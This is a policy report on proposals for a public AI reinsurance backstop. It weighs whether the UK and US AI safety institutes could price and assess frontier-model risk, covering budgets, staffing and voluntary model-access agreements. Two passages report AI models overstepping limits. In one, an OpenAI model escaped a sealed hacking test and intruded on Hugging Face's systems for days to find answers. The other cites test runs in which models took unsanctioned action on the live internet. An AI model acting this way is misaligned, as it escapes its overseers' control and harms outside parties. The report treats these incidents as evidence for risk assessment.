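# AI safety institutes as technical assessors for a public AI reinsurance backstop

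## What is a public AI reinsurance backstop, and what would its technical assessor do?

A public AI reinsurance backstop is a proposed arrangement under which a government would pay for losses from artificial intelligence beyond what private insurers and the AI industry can bear. No government runs one. The idea draws on existing public schemes that back nuclear operators and terrorism insurers, and several authors have developed versions of it for AI since 2024.

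In every version, whoever promises to pay for a disaster needs to estimate how likely it is, but the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, know much more about that than outsiders do. The public side would need someone with the expertise to judge them. Britain and the United States each have a government body that already tests these companies' models, so people tend to look there first for that expertise.

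### How a tower of cover works

An insurer collects a premium and in return promises to pay a much larger sum if a loss occurs. It can afford to do this because it insures many customers, and most of their losses fall in different years. Underwriting is deciding whether to cover a customer, on what conditions and at what price. Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance, for years when claims exceed their funds. Under a state backstop, the government pays the part of the loss that is too large for the reinsurers.

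For very large risks the parties stack these promises in layers, which the trade calls a tower. American nuclear power has the clearest example, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, describe its three layers. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government comes last. With those layers, three invented accidents would divide like this:

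| Damage from one accident | Private insurers pay | Industry pool pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | nothing | nothing |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $4.5 billion | nothing |
| $40 billion | $500 million | $13 billion | $26.5 billion |

The retention is the part of a loss that the insured or its private insurer pays first. A layer's attachment point is the size of loss at which it starts to pay, here $500 million for the pool and $13.5 billion for the government.

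The expected yearly loss to a layer is its pure premium. If an accident costing *L* has a yearly probability *p*, a layer that pays everything above an attachment point *A* has a pure premium of *p* × (*L* − *A*), added up over every size of accident larger than *A*. If the $40 billion accident is the only one that can reach the government, and it has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the government's pure premium is $26.5 million. Raising the probability estimate to one in a hundred makes the premium ten times as large, $265 million, even though the tower is the same. An insurer also adds a risk load, a charge for its own uncertainty and for the cost of keeping capital ready.

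When insurers have records, they start with a base rate, the usual frequency of a loss, and multiply it by a relativity, which adjusts for the particular customer. A driver with a relativity of 1.5 pays 50% more than the standard price.

Prices also affect who buys insurance and how they behave. An insurer that cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one must charge both the same. Adverse selection occurs when the careful developer finds this too expensive and leaves, while the careless one stays. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, and it is a large part of the reason for leaving the insured with a retention, a share of the loss they must bear themselves.

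### Why the private market may not be enough

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a one per cent chance in any year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects about 100 a year and will seldom see fewer than 80 or more than 120, so modest reserves are enough. But if all 10,000 businesses run on the same AI model, and claims arise only when that model fails, they will all claim at once. The expected yearly loss is still $100 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of every 100, on average.

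AI use is closer to the second case than insurers would like. Three model providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, by Trout and colleagues' count. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, one of their co-authors, has said that insurers cannot afford a provider's mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The remark appears in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper also cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had secured cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. The available cover is small even beside ordinary litigation, let alone a catastrophe, since Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

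Insurers also lack the loss history they need to price AI risk. Recorded AI losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline to Anthropic's settlement, so actuaries have no typical claim to price from. Waiting for more claims may not solve this. Trout and colleagues use an estimate that the length of task AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, so claims data would describe systems that customers had already replaced.

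Private capital also has limits. Trout and colleagues think that catastrophes "reaching the low tens of billions" would strain private markets without exceeding them. They class larger risks, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons, as societal-scale. They compare such an attack to the COVID-19 pandemic, which they estimate caused over $10 trillion in direct health losses in the United States alone, more than any fund holds.

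Another argument for acting early is that governments already provide an implicit backstop. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that a government cannot credibly promise to leave disaster victims without relief or to let a critical industry collapse. Developers therefore already have a guarantee they don't pay for, and an explicit scheme could at least charge them for it. Trout concedes that this argument doesn't extend to existential catastrophes, where a government's promise to pay would be as worthless as a company's.

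Some existing public cover applies to AI in limited ways. The US terrorism insurance programme can cover a cyberattack that the government certifies as terrorism, but it would not cover a disaster caused by an AI model with no terrorist involved. In March 2026, four Chinese agencies called for a national risk-reserve system to support insurance in priority technologies, including AI. CSIS describes it as a plan with pilot zones, and its stated aim is faster adoption.

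### Who would judge the risk?

The proposals differ first in whom the state would insure. A public reinsurer covers private insurance companies, which sell policies to developers. Because the insurer has its own money at stake, it has reason to examine the developer closely, and the technical assessor would add to its underwriter's judgement. Under a public indemnity, the state covers the developer directly, so the assessor may have to judge the risk alone.

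Trout (2024) makes the clearest case for direct indemnity. Any developer whose training run passed a set threshold of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each run. Trout prefers this to reinsurance because the fee falls directly on the party that creates the risk. The fee would depend on "effective compute", the number of calculations in the run multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. A run of 10²⁶ calculations with algorithms twice as efficient as the reference would count as 2 × 10²⁶.

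Trout also harshly criticizes older public schemes that priced this way. American nuclear operators paid indemnity fees equal to a plant's maximum power output times a fixed multiplier, so running the plant more safely could not lower the fee. A fee based on compute seems to have the same weakness. Trout's AI fee is meant to overcome it through a regular survey of experts, including developers, with payments that reward honest answers. He chose a survey because he doubted that a public agency could do the job alone, since its estimates would be costly and it would struggle to learn what well-resourced companies know. The US AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, might support the scheme by estimating the efficiency factor and by answering the survey alongside the other experts.

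*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes a three-tier plan. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the extreme ones. The pool would cover smaller losses than the one in nuclear insurance, which exists for major accidents. The plan would control developers through "adaptive eligibility criteria" for cover, so some body would have to write the criteria, revise them as the technology changed, and check each developer against them.

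By July 2026, Trout was the lead author of a much larger project, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose 37 authors include staff of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that sells AI insurance and would gain from a bigger market. Most of the paper concerns everyday losses from AI agents. For catastrophes, it outlines layers of cover, with private insurers handling pricing and claims, possibly a mutual through which frontier developers would insure one another, and the state above them. Insurers would do most of the risk assessment, relying on standards, audits and technical tests. The government would provide insurance capacity and perhaps some information, such as summary scores from classified tests. In return for its backing, it could demand security measures, transparency or premiums.

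CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop but not put it in place until loss data exist. Its paper calls at one point for a scheme like the terrorism programme, but in its formal recommendation CSIS prefers the nuclear model, because federal money would pay only after industry money was used up, so everyone who pays first would still have a stake in preventing the loss. CSIS wants independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies licensed by government, to check insured systems. CAISI, the American testing body, would help to bring the competing standards together. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, sponsored the paper.

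CSIS also gives sizes for the layers of an AI tower, about $500 million of private retention and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. It attributes both figures to the AIUC report, but that attribution is doubtful. In the report's text, $500 million is the nuclear insurers' layer, alongside the $13 billion nuclear pool, and "low tens of billions" is the size of catastrophe that private markets as a whole might just withstand. The report's diagram of an AI tower is labeled "hypothetical", with a note that its proportions are illustrative. The figures therefore appear to be taken from nuclear insurance and should not be treated as an estimate of what AI needs. CSIS says the precise sums matter less than the order in which the layers pay. That may be true for a legislator, but an assessor needs the sums because the attachment point determines which accidents it has to consider.

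It is also unclear whose losses the state would cover. Trout's 2024 scheme concerns the liability of a handful of developers. CSIS is at least as concerned about the thousands of businesses that use one model and would all claim at once. The same defect in a developer's model can cause both kinds of loss, so an assessor would need to examine the model in either case. But the businesses' losses also depend on how each one uses the model, and a body that tests models would see little of that.

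### The case for leaving it to the market

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), two senior American scholars of insurance and liability law, predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They observe that existing liability policies already cover much of this liability without mentioning AI. Policies that explicitly name AI are beginning to appear, as cyber policies once did, and cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also advise considering AI liability one category at a time, because a difficulty with one type of claim need not affect the others.

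This argument is persuasive for ordinary losses, and AIUC would agree with much of it. CSIS notes that several firms began writing explicit AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without federal help, though with low limits. The cyber insurance market, which Abraham and Sharkey present as a success, is a weaker precedent for extreme losses. In May 2026, when the US Treasury was asking whether its terrorism programme should do more about cyber losses, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) argued for public support in extreme cases, saying that the market was unlikely to solve the problem of many simultaneous cyber claims on its own, or fast enough.

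CSIS replies to the objection that three of its four recommendations would only improve information and checking, and so would hasten the market that Abraham and Sharkey expect. It also argues that the backstop would cost nothing if the market copes by itself, because nobody would call on the public money. But taxpayers who carry a one-in-a-thousand risk of paying $26.5 billion bear a cost even in years when they pay nothing. A free guarantee can also make those it covers less careful, a fault that CSIS itself, following the AIUC paper, finds in the terrorism programme. And the government would have to employ its assessor from the first day, whether or not a disaster occurred.

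### The assessor's four tasks

Before cover begins, someone must decide which developers may or must have it. The decision is yes or no, and fairly rough evidence can be enough to apply a minimum standard. Where insurance is compulsory and a public body sets the terms of admission, refusing a developer cover comes close to refusing it permission to operate, which would resemble the licensing regime Stetler hopes to avoid. An assessor in that position would hold a regulator's power, even if its statute did not call it a regulator.

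Setting a price requires estimating both the probability of a loss and its size. Insurers could help with the size. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government write detailed AI disaster scenarios each year and require insurers to estimate the losses, as the Treasury already does for terrorism. In one terrorism exercise, the estimated losses from an attack on nuclear plants totaled more than $240 billion. Insurers are well placed to make these estimates, since losing a hospital's computers costs much the same whether or not AI caused the outage. But the exercises assume that the disaster has happened, so a technical assessor would have the harder task of estimating how often a given developer's model would cause it.

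Insurers usually limit moral hazard by setting conditions that apply during the policy. These might require a developer to guard its models against theft, keep certain safeguards switched on or report serious incidents. If the length of task that agents can handle doubles every four months, however, it grows eightfold over a twelve-month policy, and the model that the assessor examined in January may be a minor product by December. The assessor would therefore need to test again whenever a model changed materially, rather than once a year, and the contract would have to specify the consequence of a bad result, such as a higher price, a suspension or an exclusion for that model.

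After a disaster, someone must determine whether the loss qualifies. CSIS wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total loss must be to open the state's layer, and which official certifies the event, as the Treasury secretary does under the terrorism programme. It cites the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 as a warning. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion, and they settled only in January 2024. The trigger is comparatively easy for nuclear reactors because their locations are known, but an AI failure may surface in thousands of places at once, with no obvious common cause.

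An incident in July 2026 illustrates, on a small scale, the work an assessor would do. On 16 July the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had spent most of four days in its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI, which had escaped a sealed test of hacking ability and gone looking for the answers. Hugging Face then asked for a full log of what the agents had done, which OpenAI had not agreed to provide when CSIS wrote about the incident. In an insured catastrophe, the assessor would need a right to those logs, and skills closer to a crash investigator's than a product tester's. A minister could still make the final decision, with the assessor reporting only on what the model did.

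### The two candidates

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025, Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses CAISI because most of the writing on AI insurance still uses that name.

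The agency's place in government may also be changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a story in The Information, reports that the administration plans to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House.

In June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that restricted releases and worn-out public benchmarks leave underwriters unable to evaluate frontier models, so that they "price uncertainty rather than risk". AI safety institutes can examine these models more closely. UK AISI reported in August 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, a count few insurers could have produced themselves. CAISI's work also overlaps with the disasters a backstop would cover. Its mandate, on NIST's official page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards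 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those related to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate also makes the centre industry's main point of contact in the federal government, but it does not mention insurance.

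## Do the institutes have the people and money to underwrite?

Neither institute has a budget for insurance work, so an assessor would need new money or a share of what governments now provide for testing. UK AISI has much more money than its counterpart. The British science and technology department budgeted £66 million for it in the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the following four (DSIT, 2025). The department set the lower figure to maintain current operations, which leaves no obvious room for insurance work.

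HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has since promised the institute another £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, without giving a period. If spread over the three financial years from April 2027, the money would raise the annual budget to £100 million. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the institute would also move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

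Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects, to spend over 2025 and 2026. Counting half the loan, it had about $15 million for the year.

The loan explains most of the difference between two published comparisons. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November 2026, puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Neither article includes its calculation, but the official figures fit both. At about $1.34 to the pound, the rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, £66 million is $89 million, or 5.9 times $15 million, and £60 million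 is about $80 million, or eight times $10 million. The November comparison is probably the better guide now, because the loan covered only 2025 and 2026, and the 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September.

### Staff and pay

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* advert listed about 200 staff, over 100 of them technical. NIST's page on CAISI gives no headcount, but Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, which would put CAISI below about 67 people if the comparison covers everyone. Moving three senior officials to the White House would be a real loss to a body that small, which has already had other departures and has no permanent director.

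Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. But the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but it suggests that a larger staff finds more.

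The UK and US governments pay their best technical people about the same. Most of UK AISI's technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* advert of August 2026. Almost half of the top salary is a technical allowance of £70,395, added to a civil service base of £74,605. The total is about $195,000, and the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington was $195,200 in 2025.

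Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with attracting top people even though private employers pay more. They warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset. They want the institute to help build a British industry of AI testing firms, but concede that even this would take it beyond its remit as a security research body; underwriting would take it further beyond that remit.

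UK AISI also needed special permission to hire as it does. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), it was competing for people who expect to start work about a week after applying. The Commission, which enforces fair competition for civil service jobs, agreed to exempt certain groups of posts after AISI's department argued that it could not find the skills elsewhere in government. The law allows such exceptions for urgent needs and for a fixed period. An assessor could probably use the same route to recruit quickly, but short appointments suit research projects better than insurance, where someone may have to explain in 2031 why a developer got the terms it did in 2028.

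### What a larger CAISI would cost

In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of CAISI's existing duties. It took most of the tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, estimated the staff needed for each, and compared the results with bodies such as UK AISI. A "limited" centre could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards for $26 million a year. An "equipped" centre that carried out every task would need $84 million, roughly what Britain already spends.

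The think tank estimates the all-in cost of one technical employee at about $350,000, by multiplying a salary of $195,200 by 1.8, which is about the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries. In the equipped version, $24.6 million goes to developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to monitoring AI and running the evaluations, $10.2 million to sharing findings and working with industry and foreign governments, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. These add up to $52 million, enough for about 150 technical employees. Support staff, other overheads, outside contracts and computing account for the rest of the $84 million.

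None of this pays for underwriting. Some of it, such as research on how other countries adopt AI, would hardly help an underwriter. The costing also assumes that tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers can move to other work. UK AISI's experience suggests otherwise, at least for hacking, where its team keeps building more realistic simulated networks. An insurer would need tests that keep up with the models it covers.

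The proposed funding is closer to the limited version. The president's 2027 budget request includes $27 million for CAISI, with an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and studies of AI progress. Officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the Institute for Progress regards as a significant jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks.

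Congress has been considering less money. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, which he then withdrew. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

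Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. That cap could matter as much to an assessor as its budget. The bill had not become law when Transformer reported on it in July, and in November the Associated Press still put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and have CAISI license the private verifiers that CSIS favours, but a dispute over its effect on state laws left it with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

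A backstop might bring in money another way. According to the Institute for Progress, other agencies can buy evaluation work from CAISI under the Economy Act. If the Treasury ran the backstop, it could presumably pay for assessments without waiting for a larger CAISI budget. The think tank treats such purchases as a stopgap, and it would be hard to recruit permanent staff with temporary funding.

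### Skills that testing does not require

If a model breaks into a simulated company network in six out of ten test attempts, an underwriter would still need to know how often people will use it to attack real companies, what the damage would cost, and which policies would cover it. Insurers employ several kinds of specialist to work this out.

Actuaries estimate the frequency and size of losses and use these to calculate the pure premium and the risk load. With so few AI losses on record, much of their work would be deciding how much to charge for uncertainty. Catastrophe modellers simulate thousands of possible disasters and add up the insured damage from each. They model hurricanes using wind speeds, building types and property values, but for AI they would need to know which businesses depend on which AI model and how fast a failure would spread among them.

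Policy-wording specialists define what counts as a single event and what the policy excludes, and claims specialists apply those words after a loss. The long dispute between Merck and its insurers over NotPetya shows how much money can depend on an exclusion. Governance auditors would check whether a developer keeps its promises. They would look at who can overrule a decision to delay a release, whether staff report incidents, and whether the required safeguards are still switched on.

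There is no public sign that either institute employs actuaries for this work. UK AISI's advert for a director lists research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security. Its *About* page describes staff from AI companies, universities, nonprofits, the intelligence services and startups, but doesn't mention insurance. On its *Careers* page in late November 2026, the institute sought "researchers, engineers, policy analysts and operators" but listed no open technical roles. The duties NIST gives CAISI cover standards, evaluations, foreign AI systems and work with other agencies, none of which calls for an actuary. Someone with actuarial training may work at either institute under another title.

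The Federation of American Scientists' plan for a bigger American centre also includes no one to estimate losses or settle claims. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes 80 to 150 technical staff and an annual budget of $67–155 million. The centre would assign 40–60% of staff to technical research and 25–35% to security operations, with smaller shares for policy and support. The policy group would do some risk assessment, and the support group would include some lawyers.

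Of these skills, governance auditing is the closest to what UK AISI already does. Its staff test safeguards, and the institute says it has privileged access to developers' methods. An engineer who finds that a safeguard fails has done part of an auditor's job, but may not be able to tell whether the company's board knew about the failure.

These specialists should be easier to find than frontier AI researchers, because insurers and accountancy firms already employ them. Pay could still be a problem. UK AISI gives technical staff an allowance for their expertise in frontier AI, and it isn't clear that an actuary would qualify. Without the allowance, even the institute's highest technical grade pays only £74,605. The assessor could leave some of this work to insurers or outside firms.

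### A rough staffing estimate

The published costings leave out underwriting, so any estimate for it must rest on assumptions. Suppose the backstop covers six developers, and each makes four releases a year that are important enough for a full round of tests. A round takes 12 people four weeks and covers cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, safeguards, and how the model behaves when it works on its own. After leave, public holidays and learning days, a UK AISI employee has about 44 working weeks a year. Testing alone would therefore take about 26 people (6 × 4 × 12 × 4 ÷ 44).

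| Work | Assumption | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Testing new releases | Six developers, four rounds each | 26 |
| Building and updating tests | One builder for each tester | 26 |
| Checking developers between releases | Three engineers or auditors per developer | 18 |
| Pricing and catastrophe modelling | One shared team | 10 |
| Policy wording, claims and investigations | One shared team | 6 |
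| Management and support | One for every six people above | 14 |
| **Total** | | **100** |

The allowance for building tests may be low, since the Institute for Progress budgets almost twice as much for developing evaluations and standards as for monitoring AI and running the tests. By its method, 100 people at $350,000 each would cost $35 million a year. Adding 10% for other overheads, then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing, makes about $45 million, or roughly $450,000 per person. UK AISI's £60 million budget is about $400,000 for each of its 200 staff, so the estimate is at least in the right range. It excludes any secure facility for storing developers' models, which would add greatly to the cost. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that its proposed centre, which would include such a facility, would cost $155–275 million to set up.

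CAISI could not do this job at its present size. The estimated cost is three times the $15 million it had in 2026, and the work would probably take more people than CAISI employs in total. Even $27 million would fall well short, and that money already has other purposes.

UK AISI is much closer. It has tested more than 30 advanced models since its launch in November 2023 (DSIT, 2026), or around 13 a year. The estimate assumes 24 rounds a year, so the institute would have to test almost twice as fast, though its technical team has grown since launch. If the same tests could serve both government and insurers, it would mainly need to add the auditors, pricing staff, claims staff and their support, about 40 people at roughly $18 million (£14 million) a year. The extra £120 million could pay for them for several years, but the government promised that money for other work.

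### Few developers, many releases

The job is arguably small. A commercial insurer may have thousands of customers, while this assessor would have about six, and its staff could get to know each of them well. If each developer needed only one full round of tests a year, when its policy renewed, the assessor would need 56 people and $25 million a year under the same assumptions. Developers could easily afford even the $45 million version, which comes to less than $8 million a year for each of the six, or less than 1% of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

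But having so few customers also makes each judgement more important. A car insurer can misjudge many drivers and still set the right average price, because it overestimates some risks and underestimates others. With six developers, the errors may not balance, and a single misjudged developer could cause the whole loss.

Frequent releases increase the work much more. If each developer makes eight major releases a year, the total rises to 161 people and $73 million, mostly because of the extra testers and test builders. Each round may also take longer as models improve. The Institute for Progress explains that evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to find its best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check how it reached an answer. In its August advert, UK AISI mentions models that can work independently for days, and expects its cyber team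 to move faster and deliver more complex evaluations over the next year. AI tools could take over some of this labour, which would make the estimate too high.

An assessor could save effort by giving minor updates a lighter test, but someone would have to decide which updates are minor, and a developer facing a higher premium would have reason to describe a major change as a small one. Releases also tend to cluster when companies compete. If three developers launched models in the same month, the assessor would need 36 testers at once under these assumptions, ten more than it would have if it staffed for the yearly average.

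Frequent releases make the job large even with few developers. Building and running the tests takes 52 of the 100 staff, while pricing, policy wording and claims take 16, so the missing insurance skills are a smaller budget problem than the testing.

Whether $45 million is good value depends on the size of the risk. In the nuclear-style example of a $40 billion accident, the state's pure premium is $26.5 million if the odds of an accident are one in a thousand a year, so the $45 million exceeds it. If the odds are one in a hundred, the $45 million is only about a sixth of the premium. At one in a thousand, better pricing alone could not justify a full-time assessor, and the case for one would depend on whether it could prevent accidents through admission standards and policy conditions.

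## Is voluntary access to models enough for an underwriter?

An assessor can enforce only the admission standards and policy conditions it can check, and neither institute can compel a developer to show it anything. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements have given testers early and sometimes deep access, but they would leave large gaps for an insurer.

### What the agreements provide

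OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024, each through a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to "major new models" before and after public release, and joint research on testing them and reducing their risks. NIST did not say how long before release the testers would receive a model. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the memoranda as non-binding, so a company could apparently withhold a model without breaking a contract.

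In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives more detail on the depth of access. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can find out what the models can do without those limits. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST again gave no timetable and did not say whether a company could refuse.

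The Commerce Department's announcement of these agreements stayed online for less than a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that the link had stopped working by 11 May and later led to CAISI's website. Officials gave no reason. The agreements apparently survived, since CAISI went on testing, but an insurer that relied on them would want to read the terms. The insurer could not count on published results either. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer, although NIST has since listed an assessment of a Chinese model released that month.

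Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to give UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models for three years. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) also provides for the two sides to exchange information about emerging security risks. The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it does not define "priority".

AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July 2026 that UK AISI was also getting recent core models from OpenAI and Anthropic before deployment. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports his evidence and gives an example of how deep the access can go. In its July tests of AI agents, the institute turned off the developers' own filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

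| Arrangement | Timing | Depth | Models used only inside the company | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with OpenAI and Anthropic (2024, since renegotiated) | Before and after release, with no number of days | Joint research on capabilities, risks and remedies | No mention | Non-binding in 2024; new terms not public |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (2026) | Before and after release, with no number of days | Often without full safeguards; classified testing possible | No mention, though CAISI has tested unreleased models | No public terms |
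| UK AISI with Google DeepMind (2025) | "Priority" access, with no number of days | Technical access, shared information and joint research | No mention | Voluntary and non-binding |
| UK AISI with OpenAI and Anthropic (as of July 2026) | Before deployment, for recent core models | Some tests with hacking filters off | No mention | Voluntary |

The omission of internal models matters because a developer can cause damage before it sells anything. In one of OpenAI's own tests, its AI broke into Hugging Face with no customer involved. CAISI's work on unreleased models does not solve this problem, since a company might share only the models it intends to release.

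British access to new models was in doubt in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that UK AISI would not get new models from either company, and noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The White House had also decided to block British officials from testing advanced American models, but had reversed that decision by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report that Butcher (2026) cites in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*.

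Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe UK AISI as dependent on developers' goodwill. The autumn's events suggest that it also needs the American government's. An insurer that priced a twelve-month policy in January based on UK AISI's tests could, by September, have been covering new models that the institute had never examined.

### The June order and Anthropic's models

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, formalised early government access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer may then give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sending it to "other trusted partners" chosen to receive it early. An earlier draft had a 90-day timeline, which Trump's former AI adviser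 David Sacks objected to (Subramanian and Eastland, *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly authorises no licensing or preclearance requirement.

The order's access scheme would be of limited use to an insurer. Its threshold concerns hacking, so a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would fall outside it. The order does not name CAISI, and the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of several officials whom the scheme's designers must consult. The order also attaches confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements to the government's access, which might stop a tester from sharing a result with an underwriter.

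The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the White House does not plan to publish it. The Morning Dispatch's *The new secret White House AI rulebook* reports that only participating companies will know the details, so an insurer outside the process could not tell what a model had gone through.

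By then, the government had already shown that it could act without a developer's consent. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the Commerce Department used export control powers to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. News reports said users could get around some of the safeguards. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone, as the law firm Paul Weiss (2026) explains. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*.

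CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle for influence among cabinet members, presidential advisers and business leaders. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and that its head at the time, Chris Fall, received a briefing on the model's abilities. Nobody in the federal government is legally required to consider CAISI's findings. A law that made it the assessor for a backstop would have to specify what follows from those findings, or officials could ignore them when setting a developer's terms.

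Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, regards the whole system as licensing in practice. He describes it this way in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, and explains his reasoning at greater length in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that no single step amounted to a licence, but once the government had pulled one company's models, every other developer had reason to treat a request as an instruction. He allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate in itself, and wants Congress to replace the arrangement with public rules and court review.

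Conner is persuasive about the pressure on developers. But the holder of an ordinary licence knows what standard they met and can prove it to others, while here the standard is secret. Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An insurer therefore could not treat a model's release as evidence that the model had passed any particular test. Businesses that had built their work around Fable 5 also lost access to it for nearly three weeks during the episode, so insurers would need to settle beforehand whether a government order counts as an AI failure.

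### What an insurance applicant must disclose

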